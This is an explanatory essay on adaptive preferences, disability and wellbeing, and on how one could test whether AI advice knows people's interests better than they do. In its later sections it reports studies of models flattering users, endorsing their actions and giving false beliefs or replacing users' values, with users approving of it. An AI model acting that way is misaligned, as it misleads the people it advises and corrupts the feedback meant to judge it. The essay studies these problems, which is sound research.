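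A forced trade-off can look like an adaptive preference. *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* describes a mother who can't feed her daughter and realises that the girl will survive only if she marries a man with enough money. The paper argues that choices like hers shouldn't count as adaptive preferences. The mother may hate the marriage and wish her daughter could stay at home. An outsider who decided that she had absorbed her society's view of girls would be wrong about what she wants, and would be ignoring the one person who understands the options.

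Some of Sen's widows may have been making a similar bargain. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* cites Khader's point that a widow's preferences may be a rational response to circumstances that are unlikely to change. A widow who goes hungry so that her children can eat may care more about them than about herself, or she may expect them to look after her later. The paper therefore separates two questions that people tend to confuse when they call preferences "adaptive". The widow's contentment is a bad guide to how much food and health care she is owed, but it could still be a fairly good guide to what is best for her, given what she can get.

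Only the second question bears on whether a model could know her interests better than she does. The paper says a preference is adaptive in this sense if the person would be better off dropping it and getting what they would then want. Both parts are necessary. The fox would gain from wanting the grapes only if he could reach them. Otherwise he would be just as hungry and more disappointed. If a model convinced Jayamma that her wages were unjust and nothing else changed, she might be left with the same pay and a new grievance. Nussbaum would call even that progress, because Jayamma would understand that she has a right to better treatment. Discontent can also lead people to change their situation, as it did when the village women began to protest.

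### How disabled people rate their lives

Disabled people often say their lives are good, and others often doubt it. In 1999, Albrecht and Devlieger named this the disability paradox after interviewing 153 people with a range of physical disabilities. According to *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?*, 54.3% of those with moderate to serious disabilities said their quality of life was good or excellent. In an earlier study, the stroke researchers found that over 70% of stroke survivors rated their health as good or excellent, though most still had some disability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026) reports that most disabled people rate their quality of life as high, and much higher than non-disabled people estimate.

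Some writers have gone further and said that disability makes little lasting difference to happiness. Hiller (2023), in *How Does Disability Affect Wellbeing?*, points out that a 1978 study they often cite, by Philip Brickman and colleagues, did not show that people with spinal cord injuries soon return to their earlier level of happiness. About a year after their injuries, the 29 people in the study rated their general happiness at 2.96 out of 5, and remembered it as 4.41 before. That is a large drop, even if some of them remembered their old lives too fondly. But it was smaller than the researchers had expected, and the average was still above the scale's midpoint of 2.5.

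Hiller reviewed the wider literature and concluded that disabled people have significantly lower wellbeing on average, and that prejudice and poor access probably don't explain all of the difference. He also found that disabled people in wealthy countries typically lead good lives. In his summary for the Blog of the APA, *How Disability Affects Well-being* (2025), he stresses how much the effect varies by condition. Adults with cerebral palsy or spina bifida, which people have from birth, have about the same wellbeing as non-disabled adults. Multiple sclerosis and spinal cord injury lower wellbeing partly through chronic pain and poor sleep, which a more accommodating society wouldn't entirely remove.

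So outsiders seem right that disability tends to lower wellbeing but wrong about how much. They could also easily be wrong about a particular person, since some people say their disability has made their lives better.

### Explaining the gap

One explanation is that outsiders make the usual forecasting errors, focusing on the bad side of the disability and underestimating how much people adapt. Both *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?* and *Adaptation and illness severity* cite underestimated adaptation as one reason patients rate their own condition more highly than people who only imagine having it. If this is the whole explanation, the outsiders are mistaken and the disabled people's preferences need no correcting.

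But some philosophers and psychologists think adaptation distorts the ratings themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several ways people adapt, and whether each is an improvement depends on what wellbeing is. Someone who loses the use of their legs may learn to race in a wheelchair, which could make their life better on almost any theory. They may stop wanting to climb mountains, which helps if wellbeing consists in getting what one wants. They may also get used to discomfort and feel it less, which helps if wellbeing consists in feeling good. On an objective list theory, the last two changes are improvements only insofar as the list includes pleasure or satisfaction.

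A third possibility is that people use the scale differently after becoming disabled, so that a 7 no longer means what it did. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* notes that people tend to rate their health against that of people about their age, and that they answer differently when they know they are being surveyed as patients. It concludes that this can't be the main reason for the gap between patients and healthy people. Shifting scales may also hide improvements. *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?* describes patients recovering from surgery who expected their quality of life to rise but later reported no change. They may have got better and also raised their standards.

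Disabled people may also be answering a different question when they rate their lives. *A Matter of Taste?*, a study of people with ALS (a disease that gradually paralyses them) who use feeding tubes, found that they talked about the good things they could still experience instead of weighing good against bad. Someone who answers this way can give a high rating while suffering a great deal. The rating shouldn't be read as an overall score, but that doesn't mean the person is mistaken about their life.

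### Barnes's objection

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that physical disability doesn't by itself make a person worse off. Her critics can reply that disabled people who agree with her have adapted their preferences to a worse life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barnes thinks this reply begs the question, because it assumes that a disabled life is worse, which is what the two sides disagree about. The critics need independent evidence for that claim before they can use it to dismiss disabled people's testimony.

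Barnes directs the objection at Nussbaum's test in particular. If someone lacks a capability on the list and says they are flourishing, either the capability isn't essential or the person is wrong. Nussbaum hopes to justify the list partly by agreement among people whose preferences are reliable. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* warns that this argument is circular if only people who value the listed capabilities count as reliable. Nussbaum has since made the list more general. It once included using all five senses, which ruled out flourishing for anyone blind or deaf, and now includes only being able to use the senses.

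Hiller's averages rest largely on what disabled people say about their own lives. Critics who dismiss those reports as adapted therefore can't also cite them as proof that disability is bad, though anyone who trusts the reports has to accept that they are lower on average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the criteria for adaptive preferences should be the same for disability as for other major changes, such as emigrating or having a child. Few people would say that new parents are deceiving themselves just because they no longer miss their old social lives.

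Khader's test can beg the question too, depending on what counts as better conditions. If they include not being disabled, the test assumes that disability is bad. If they are limited to things like ramps, good care and fair employers, the test can distinguish between two wheelchair users. One has no particular wish to walk and would feel the same however well society treated her, so her preference is not adaptive. The other does have an adaptive preference, because she has stopped wanting an office job only since none of the offices nearby has a lift, and she would apply if one were installed.

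### By whose standard?

An outsider who calls someone's preference mistaken must be using some standard, and Ben-Moshe distinguishes internal from external paternalism by the source of that standard. In one of Ben-Moshe's cases, a doctor gives blood to a Jehovah's Witness who has refused it. The doctor's reason is that their society considers such religious beliefs mistaken, which is a standard wholly external to the patient. In another case, a Witness says he most values obeying God's will, even if it kills him, but also says he most values seeing his daughter graduate next spring. An outsider doesn't need any religious views to notice that he can't put both first.

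Ben-Moshe also asks whether the person could come to accept the standard by thinking it over, rather than through a blow to the head or a sudden conversion. If the women in Andhra Pradesh reasoned that they wanted healthy children and that dirty water was making them ill, they corrected themselves by their own values, and their later approval shows much more than if they simply absorbed the officials' values. Nussbaum makes a similar point about educational videos for poor women. Nobody would call it progress if the videos had persuaded the women to hide indoors all day, however sincerely they agreed afterwards.

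The same questions apply to Mr R., who asked to have his ventilator disconnected a few days after his riding accident. He had barely experienced the life he was judging, so he may have misjudged it as an outsider would. Evidence that other people partly adapt to such a life would be relevant by his own standards, since he had always put his wife and children first and might still enjoy their company. But Ben-Moshe says that if Mr R. talked it through for a long time and still wanted to die, his doctors should concede that this may be what he really values.

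External standards can be right. A kidnap victim who has grown fond of their captor would presumably be better off free, even if nobody could persuade them of it. But an outsider who relies on such a standard has to defend it, and knowing more about the victim's mind won't help with that.

### What a model could add

A model can compare people in different circumstances, which is hard for someone who has known only one set of circumstances. In the Calcutta survey, software given respondents' weights and medical records as well as their answers could have detected that widows complained far less than widowers who were no sicker. To test Khader's forecast in Jayamma's case, a model could look for women who moved from a kiln like hers to one with equal pay, and check whether they later objected to the old wages.

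Often, though, the data come from people under the same constraints. A model trained on the survey to rate people's health would predict that widows are usually well, and it would score highly because it was tested against their own answers. If no kiln in the region had ever paid women equally, the model would have to compare Jayamma with women elsewhere, who might differ from her in their values as well as their pay.

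A model can also pick up errors from majority opinion. Most people who write about disability are presumably not disabled, so the model may learn their exaggerated idea of how bad it is. It could then describe a paralysed man's contentment as denial, and its confidence would reflect only how many people share the mistake. Peng and colleagues found that digital twins drifted towards stereotypes even with hundreds of a person's answers, which suggests that more information about him might not fully correct the error. Giving extra weight to what people with the same condition write about their own lives would help more.

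A model has a stronger case for calling a preference distorted when it can show the person evidence from their own record. Suppose Ruth's messages show that in her second year she badly wanted to train as an accountant, that the firm refused to pay for it, and that within a month she was telling her sister how dull accountants' lives are. She has said she loves payroll ever since. Her low opinion of accountancy is suspect by Elster's test, and she may well have forgotten how it began. By Nussbaum's and Khader's tests there is nothing to correct, because a payroll manager who never became an accountant can still flourish. The model could show her the old messages and ask whether she would like to train now. If she would, it has found a mistake by her own standards. Otherwise, it would have found how her taste began, but no reason yet to think that the taste is bad for her.

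## How could the claim be tested, and what have trials of AI advice found?

Suppose Ruth's model predicts from her old messages that she would be better off training as an accountant, and Ruth disagrees. Finding out which judgment is right would require comparing both with how her life went afterwards, because the messages alone can't show it. Researchers could make that comparison for many people in four main ways.

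| Test | Criterion | The model's rival | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast contest | How people say they feel at random moments | Their own forecasts | Nobody sees how the other option would have felt |
| Held-out choices | Choices the model hasn't seen | People's own predictions of what they will choose | A choice can be a mistake |
| Later approval or regret | People's verdicts afterwards | What they had planned to do | People justify what they did, and the model may have persuaded them |
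| Random assignment to advice | Wellbeing with the advice and without it | People deciding for themselves | It gives only an average, and people drop out |

In a forecast contest, Ruth and the model would each forecast her feelings at the charity, without her seeing the model's forecast, and experience sampling would show which was closer. Even if the model's forecast were perfect, the contest would not show whether the model was right that the charity was the better choice, because if she takes that job, nobody can measure how she would have felt at the building firm that year.

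Researchers can test a model by asking it to predict held-out choices, which are choices they have kept from it. A fair comparison is how well the person predicts their own choices or, where researchers can put the same choice to them twice, how often their two answers agree. This test is easy to run because it can use existing records. But it gives the model credit for predicting that Ruth will leave a fourth letter unsent, whether or not that is good for her.

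Asking people afterwards whether they are glad they took the advice comes closer to measuring their interests. But by then the model, and their own wish to think they chose well, may have influenced their answer.

### A coin toss as the adviser

Random assignment can show what would have happened otherwise, at least on average. The best model for such a test is a study that involved no AI, *Heads or Tails* (2020) by the economist Steven Levitt. In 2013 he set up a website for people who couldn't make up their minds. They chose a question and got an instruction from a simulated coin toss, with heads usually meaning "make the change". Levitt collected 22,511 usable tosses, including 2,186 about quitting a job and 1,686 about ending a relationship. He surveyed people about their happiness before the toss and again two and six months later.

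Since the coin was random, the heads and tails groups started out alike. Six months after the toss, people with an important decision were about 11 percentage points more likely to have made the change if the coin had told them to. They were also slightly happier on average, by about 0.24 points on a ten-point scale. If the coin affected happiness only by getting some people to make the change, that whole difference must come from those people. Levitt therefore divided one figure by the other to estimate what the change did for them:

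0.241 ÷ 0.112 ≈ 2.15 points

The estimate for quitting a job was 5.2 points, but so few people quit because of the coin toss that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 to nearly 10. Levitt found no clear effect of important changes on people's reported happiness after two months.

These people were undecided, so if they had weighed their options well, neither option should have turned out much better on average. Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about big changes.

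The coin-toss result makes it harder to test an AI adviser. A program that told every hesitating person to make the change would presumably have done well in this study without any information about them. So if people who took a model's advice ended up happier than people without it, that would show that the advice was useful, but not that the model knew them. To show that, the model would also have to beat simple rules such as "if you're torn, make the change".

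Levitt's study also illustrates the problem of people dropping out. He received 13,935 completed surveys after two months but only 8,159 after six, partly because the study ended before 3,655 people were due their second survey. Missing answers do little harm if the heads and tails groups lose the same kinds of people. They would distort the result if, for example, pleased people who obeyed the coin kept replying while miserable people who obeyed it stopped.

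Levitt could partly check this because about 30% of participants had named a friend or relative, whom he also surveyed. According to these friends, people who had followed the coin were five to seven percentage points more likely to reply than people who hadn't. He estimates that this accounts for 20% to 30% of the coin's apparent influence on important decisions. He found no sign that happy people replied more often after heads than after tails, which would have undermined the results most, but at six months the groups he compared had only about 100 to 150 people. Participants were mostly young, male and educated, and many were fans of his work, so they were probably more willing than most people to follow a coin toss.

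### When the model and the person disagree

If Ruth favours the charity and the model recommends it too, the model can't improve her decision, even if both are wrong. Its advice can help or harm her only when they disagree. Here is a made-up record of 1,000 decisions between two options, assuming we know which option was better each time.

| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 620 | 160 |
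| Model wrong | 80 | 140 |

The model is right in 780 of the 1,000 cases and the person in 700. Because there are only two options, they agree whenever both are wrong, so they disagree in only 240 cases. The model is right in 160 of these and the person in the other 80. Someone who always followed the model would therefore make better decisions overall, but the model would be wrong in a third of the cases where its advice changed their decision.

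The overall scores, 78% for the model and 70% for the person, don't show how often the model is right when the two disagree. If the person is never right when the model is wrong, the person should always defer to it. If the two are never both wrong, they disagree in 520 of the 1,000 cases, and the model is wrong in 42% of those. Both patterns fit the same scores, so a study that reports only how accurate each side was can't show how far to trust the model when it contradicts the person.

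Some decisions also matter more than others. Suppose the 160 decisions that only the model gets right concern things like phone tariffs and are worth 1 point each, while the 80 that only the person gets right concern jobs and homes and are worth 3 each. Always following the model would then gain the person 160 points and lose them 240, leaving them worse off even though the model is right more often.

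People may well judge important decisions better than minor ones. Before the toss, Levitt's participants estimated how likely they were to make the change. On important decisions, an estimate ten percentage points higher was associated with about a six-point greater chance of making the change, compared with about three points on minor decisions. These estimates were about what people would do rather than what would be good for them, but people facing important decisions had plausibly thought harder about both.

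A model can reduce the damage by reporting its confidence, provided that confidence is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Suppose it reports 90% confidence in 100 of the disagreements and 50% in the other 140. It is then right in 90 of the first group and 70 of the second, the same total of 160.

| Disagreements | Model right | Person right | Net gain from giving way, equal stakes | Net gain if the person's correct decisions are worth 3 |
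|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 90% sure | 90 | 10 | +80 | +60 |
| Model 50% sure | 70 | 70 | 0 | −140 |
| All | 160 | 80 | +80 | −80 |

When the stakes are equal, following the model only when its confidence is high gives the full benefit of always following it, but makes 10 decisions worse instead of 80. Always following the model does more harm than good when the stakes are unequal, while following it only when its confidence is high still produces a gain.

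The model's confidence has to be calibrated for cases where the person disagrees with it. A model could be right in 90% of the cases where its confidence is 90%, but those could be mostly easy decisions where the person agrees with it anyway. If Ruth disagrees after eleven years in the job, her disagreement is some evidence that the model has missed something.

### What happened to people who took the advice

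The most relevant trial so far is reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, a 2025 paper by Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, mostly researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute. They randomly assigned 2,302 British adults to 20-minute conversations with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Most participants discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group, which had also received some advice.

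People followed serious advice about as readily as trivial advice. The share who followed the advice rose from 73.6% to 77.7% when the model had personal details about them. They were also more likely to follow advice that had surprised them, which suggests that the advice sometimes contained ideas they hadn't thought of.

Discussing a problem with the model made no lasting difference to people's wellbeing. Right after the conversation, they felt slightly worse than people who had talked about hobbies, perhaps because they had just spent 20 minutes on the problem, but the difference had gone by the follow-up. Those whose model had personal details did slightly better than those whose model had none, but no better than the hobby group.

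People who said they had followed the advice improved more than people who hadn't. But the difference was at least as large for advice about hobbies, so those who followed the advice may have been people who were ready to change something. Participants also reported for themselves whether they had followed the advice, and some may have said they had in order to seem cooperative.

Despite this result, the model may still have judged people's interests better than they did. Luettgau and colleagues compared advice with small talk, not the model's judgment with what each person would otherwise have decided. Much of the advice may have been what people already had in mind. In the made-up record above, even if everyone always followed the model, only 80 more people in 1,000 would get the better option. If the better option raised wellbeing by one point on a ten-point scale, the average would rise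 by 0.08 points, which a trial of this size could easily miss. Three weeks is also a very short time to see the effects of a career decision. In Levitt's study, the clear gains in happiness from important changes appeared only after six months.

Other studies suggest that AI advice looks better when researchers measure impressions than when they measure results. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts ranked advice from language models above the most popular advice on Reddit. They judged only the text, so the study can't show whether the advice improved anyone's life. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) tested two AI agents that helped people prepare to see a doctor. Their users felt better prepared and more confident about what to ask than users of an ordinary chatbot, and clinicians judged the conversations better suited to each patient's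 health. But the users answered immediately after the conversation, not after the appointment.

By contrast, *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) describes a seven-week trial of a nutrition chatbot. Users logged their meals daily and filled in a weekly questionnaire about their emotions. The language-model features made little or no difference to what people ate or how they felt. Technical faults interrupted the trial, so the result is only modest evidence against such chatbots.

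A person's mood right after a conversation is an especially poor test of advice. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) found that people felt happier after a few minutes of talking to a chatbot about an emotional topic than after writing alone about the same topic. Ruth could enjoy such a conversation and still get terrible advice about the charity.

### Why users' approval is a poor measure

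Companies train models on users' opinions of advice, which are easy to collect. But people tend to approve of advice that agrees with them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 language models for sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them too much. The models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 Reddit posts where other users had voted that the poster was in the wrong. The models said the poster wasn't at fault in 51% of these cases.

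They then had 800 people discuss a real quarrel of their own with either a flattering model or one willing to disagree. On a seven-point scale, those who talked to the flattering model became about one point more convinced that they had been right and about half a point less willing to apologise or put things right. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were keener to use it again.

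An apology isn't always in a person's interest, and some of these people may have been right. But Cheng and colleagues assigned the models at random, so the facts of the quarrels can't explain the extra conviction that they were right. If Ruth's model flattered her and she then said it had understood her situation perfectly, her approval would mainly be evidence of the flattery.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could give someone false beliefs, replace their values with the model's, or lead them to act against their values. In one common pattern, people asked for the exact words to send to a partner and apparently sent them unchanged. The most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than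 one conversation in a thousand. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were moderate or severe cases, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were also above average when people had apparently come to believe something false. They were well below average when people had apparently, often by their own account, acted or judged against their own values. Some had sent a message the model wrote for them and immediately regretted it. Regret can therefore expose some bad advice that early ratings miss, but people who still believe the model's mistake will go on approving of it.

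The ratings come only from users who chose to give them, and nobody knows how those users would have rated a different answer. The ratings still show that a company couldn't rely on thumbs-ups to judge whether its model could identify what was good for people.

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a model every day for five days. Some talked to a model that remembered earlier conversations, some to one that had read their answers to a long questionnaire, and the rest to one that knew nothing about them. Repeated use affected how competent, useful and close the model seemed more than access to personal information did. If Ruth came to feel over a week that a model knew her well, she might have felt much the same about one that had never seen her emails.

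Waiting longer before asking for a verdict has its own problem, because people tend to justify what they have done. Levitt asked people after two months whether they had made the correct decision, and their answers correlated only weakly with their happiness (0.18). On important decisions, being nudged towards change by the coin had already made people more likely to say they had decided correctly, but had not yet clearly made them happier. Perhaps they could tell that things were improving before their mood changed. Or, having quit a job or left a partner, they may have needed to believe it was a good idea.

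### People who ask for verdicts

In trials, researchers usually tell people to seek advice, so the results don't show how often people leave a judgment to a model in ordinary life. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, studied this with 140,834 messages that 52 American users of ChatGPT or Claude had sent since December 2022. They define oracle use as asking a model for a verdict on a personal question that has no agreed answer. Asking "Should I take the job?" would be oracle use, but asking what to consider before deciding would not.

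Oracle use grew over time. For a typical participant, the odds that a personal question was a request for a verdict rose by about 35–40% a year. Before seeing the analysis, participants ranked the ways they used AI, and only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most common one. Asking a model to make a decision came third in their combined ranking but was the most common use in their messages. When some form of oracle use was among a person's three most common uses, they ranked it near the bottom or left it out about half the time.

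Afterwards, 35 of the 52 participants expressed surprise. One wrote, "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!" Twenty-three said they used AI in general more than they wanted to, and 25 said they used it about the right amount. Nineteen planned to ask it for fewer verdicts. The sample was small, and everyone in it had agreed to hand over their conversations for analysis, so the exact proportions may not hold for other users.

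The software here did detect something about people that they didn't know, but it was only a fact about their habits, which a count of past messages could establish. Even that count relied on a language model to sort the messages, and the model's labels matched those of two human judges about 73% of the time. Nearly all the participants accepted the analysis as accurate, but people also accept false accounts of their own choices, as the switched photographs showed.

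If people don't notice how often they ask a model to decide, they can't reliably report how much of a decision was theirs. If researchers asked Ruth at the end of a trial what she would have done without the model, she would be guessing, so they have to record her view before she sees the model's advice.

### What a convincing test would need

A good test would combine Levitt's random assignment with a record of disagreements. It could work like this:

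1. People facing a choice between two options record which one they favour, how sure they are and how much the decision matters to them.
2. The model picks an option from their messages and other records without seeing their answer, and says how sure it is.
3. The researchers keep only the cases where the two disagree.
4. They randomly assign these people to one of four groups. One gets the model's recommendation and its reasons, another gets only the facts behind it, a third gets the advice of a simple rule such as "make the change", and the last gets nothing.
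5. They follow everyone for at least a year, including people who ignored the advice, and measure their feelings with experience sampling. They also collect people's ratings of their own lives and ratings by a friend.

Results from the group that gets only the facts would show how much of the model's advantage comes from information it can pass on. Comparing the model with the simple rule would help researchers avoid crediting it with insight when any push towards change would have worked. The researchers need several measures because theories of wellbeing disagree about which one counts. If the model's advice did best on every measure, that disagreement would matter much less.

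Nobody appears to have run such a trial, but one experiment in *LLMs as Oracles* included the first part of one. In it, 520 people said which way they were leaning on a real decision before and after discussing it with a chat partner. The researchers were studying how people ask for advice, so they didn't follow participants to see how the decisions turned out.

Size is one obstacle. Suppose that switching to the model's option would raise people's happiness by half a point on a ten-point scale on average, and that happiness varies between people about as much as it did in Levitt's study, with a standard deviation of roughly 2.5. If the advice moved only 11% of people to switch, as the coin did for important decisions, the average difference between two groups would be 0.055 points. A common rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group gives:

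16 × (2.5 ÷ 0.055)² ≈ 33,000

If the advice moved 40% of people, the difference would be 0.2 points and each group would need only 2,500 people. Comparing just two groups would then take 5,000 people who disagreed with the model. If people disagreed with it about a quarter of the time, as in the made-up record, the researchers would have to recruit around 21,000 people, nearly as many as tossed Levitt's coin.
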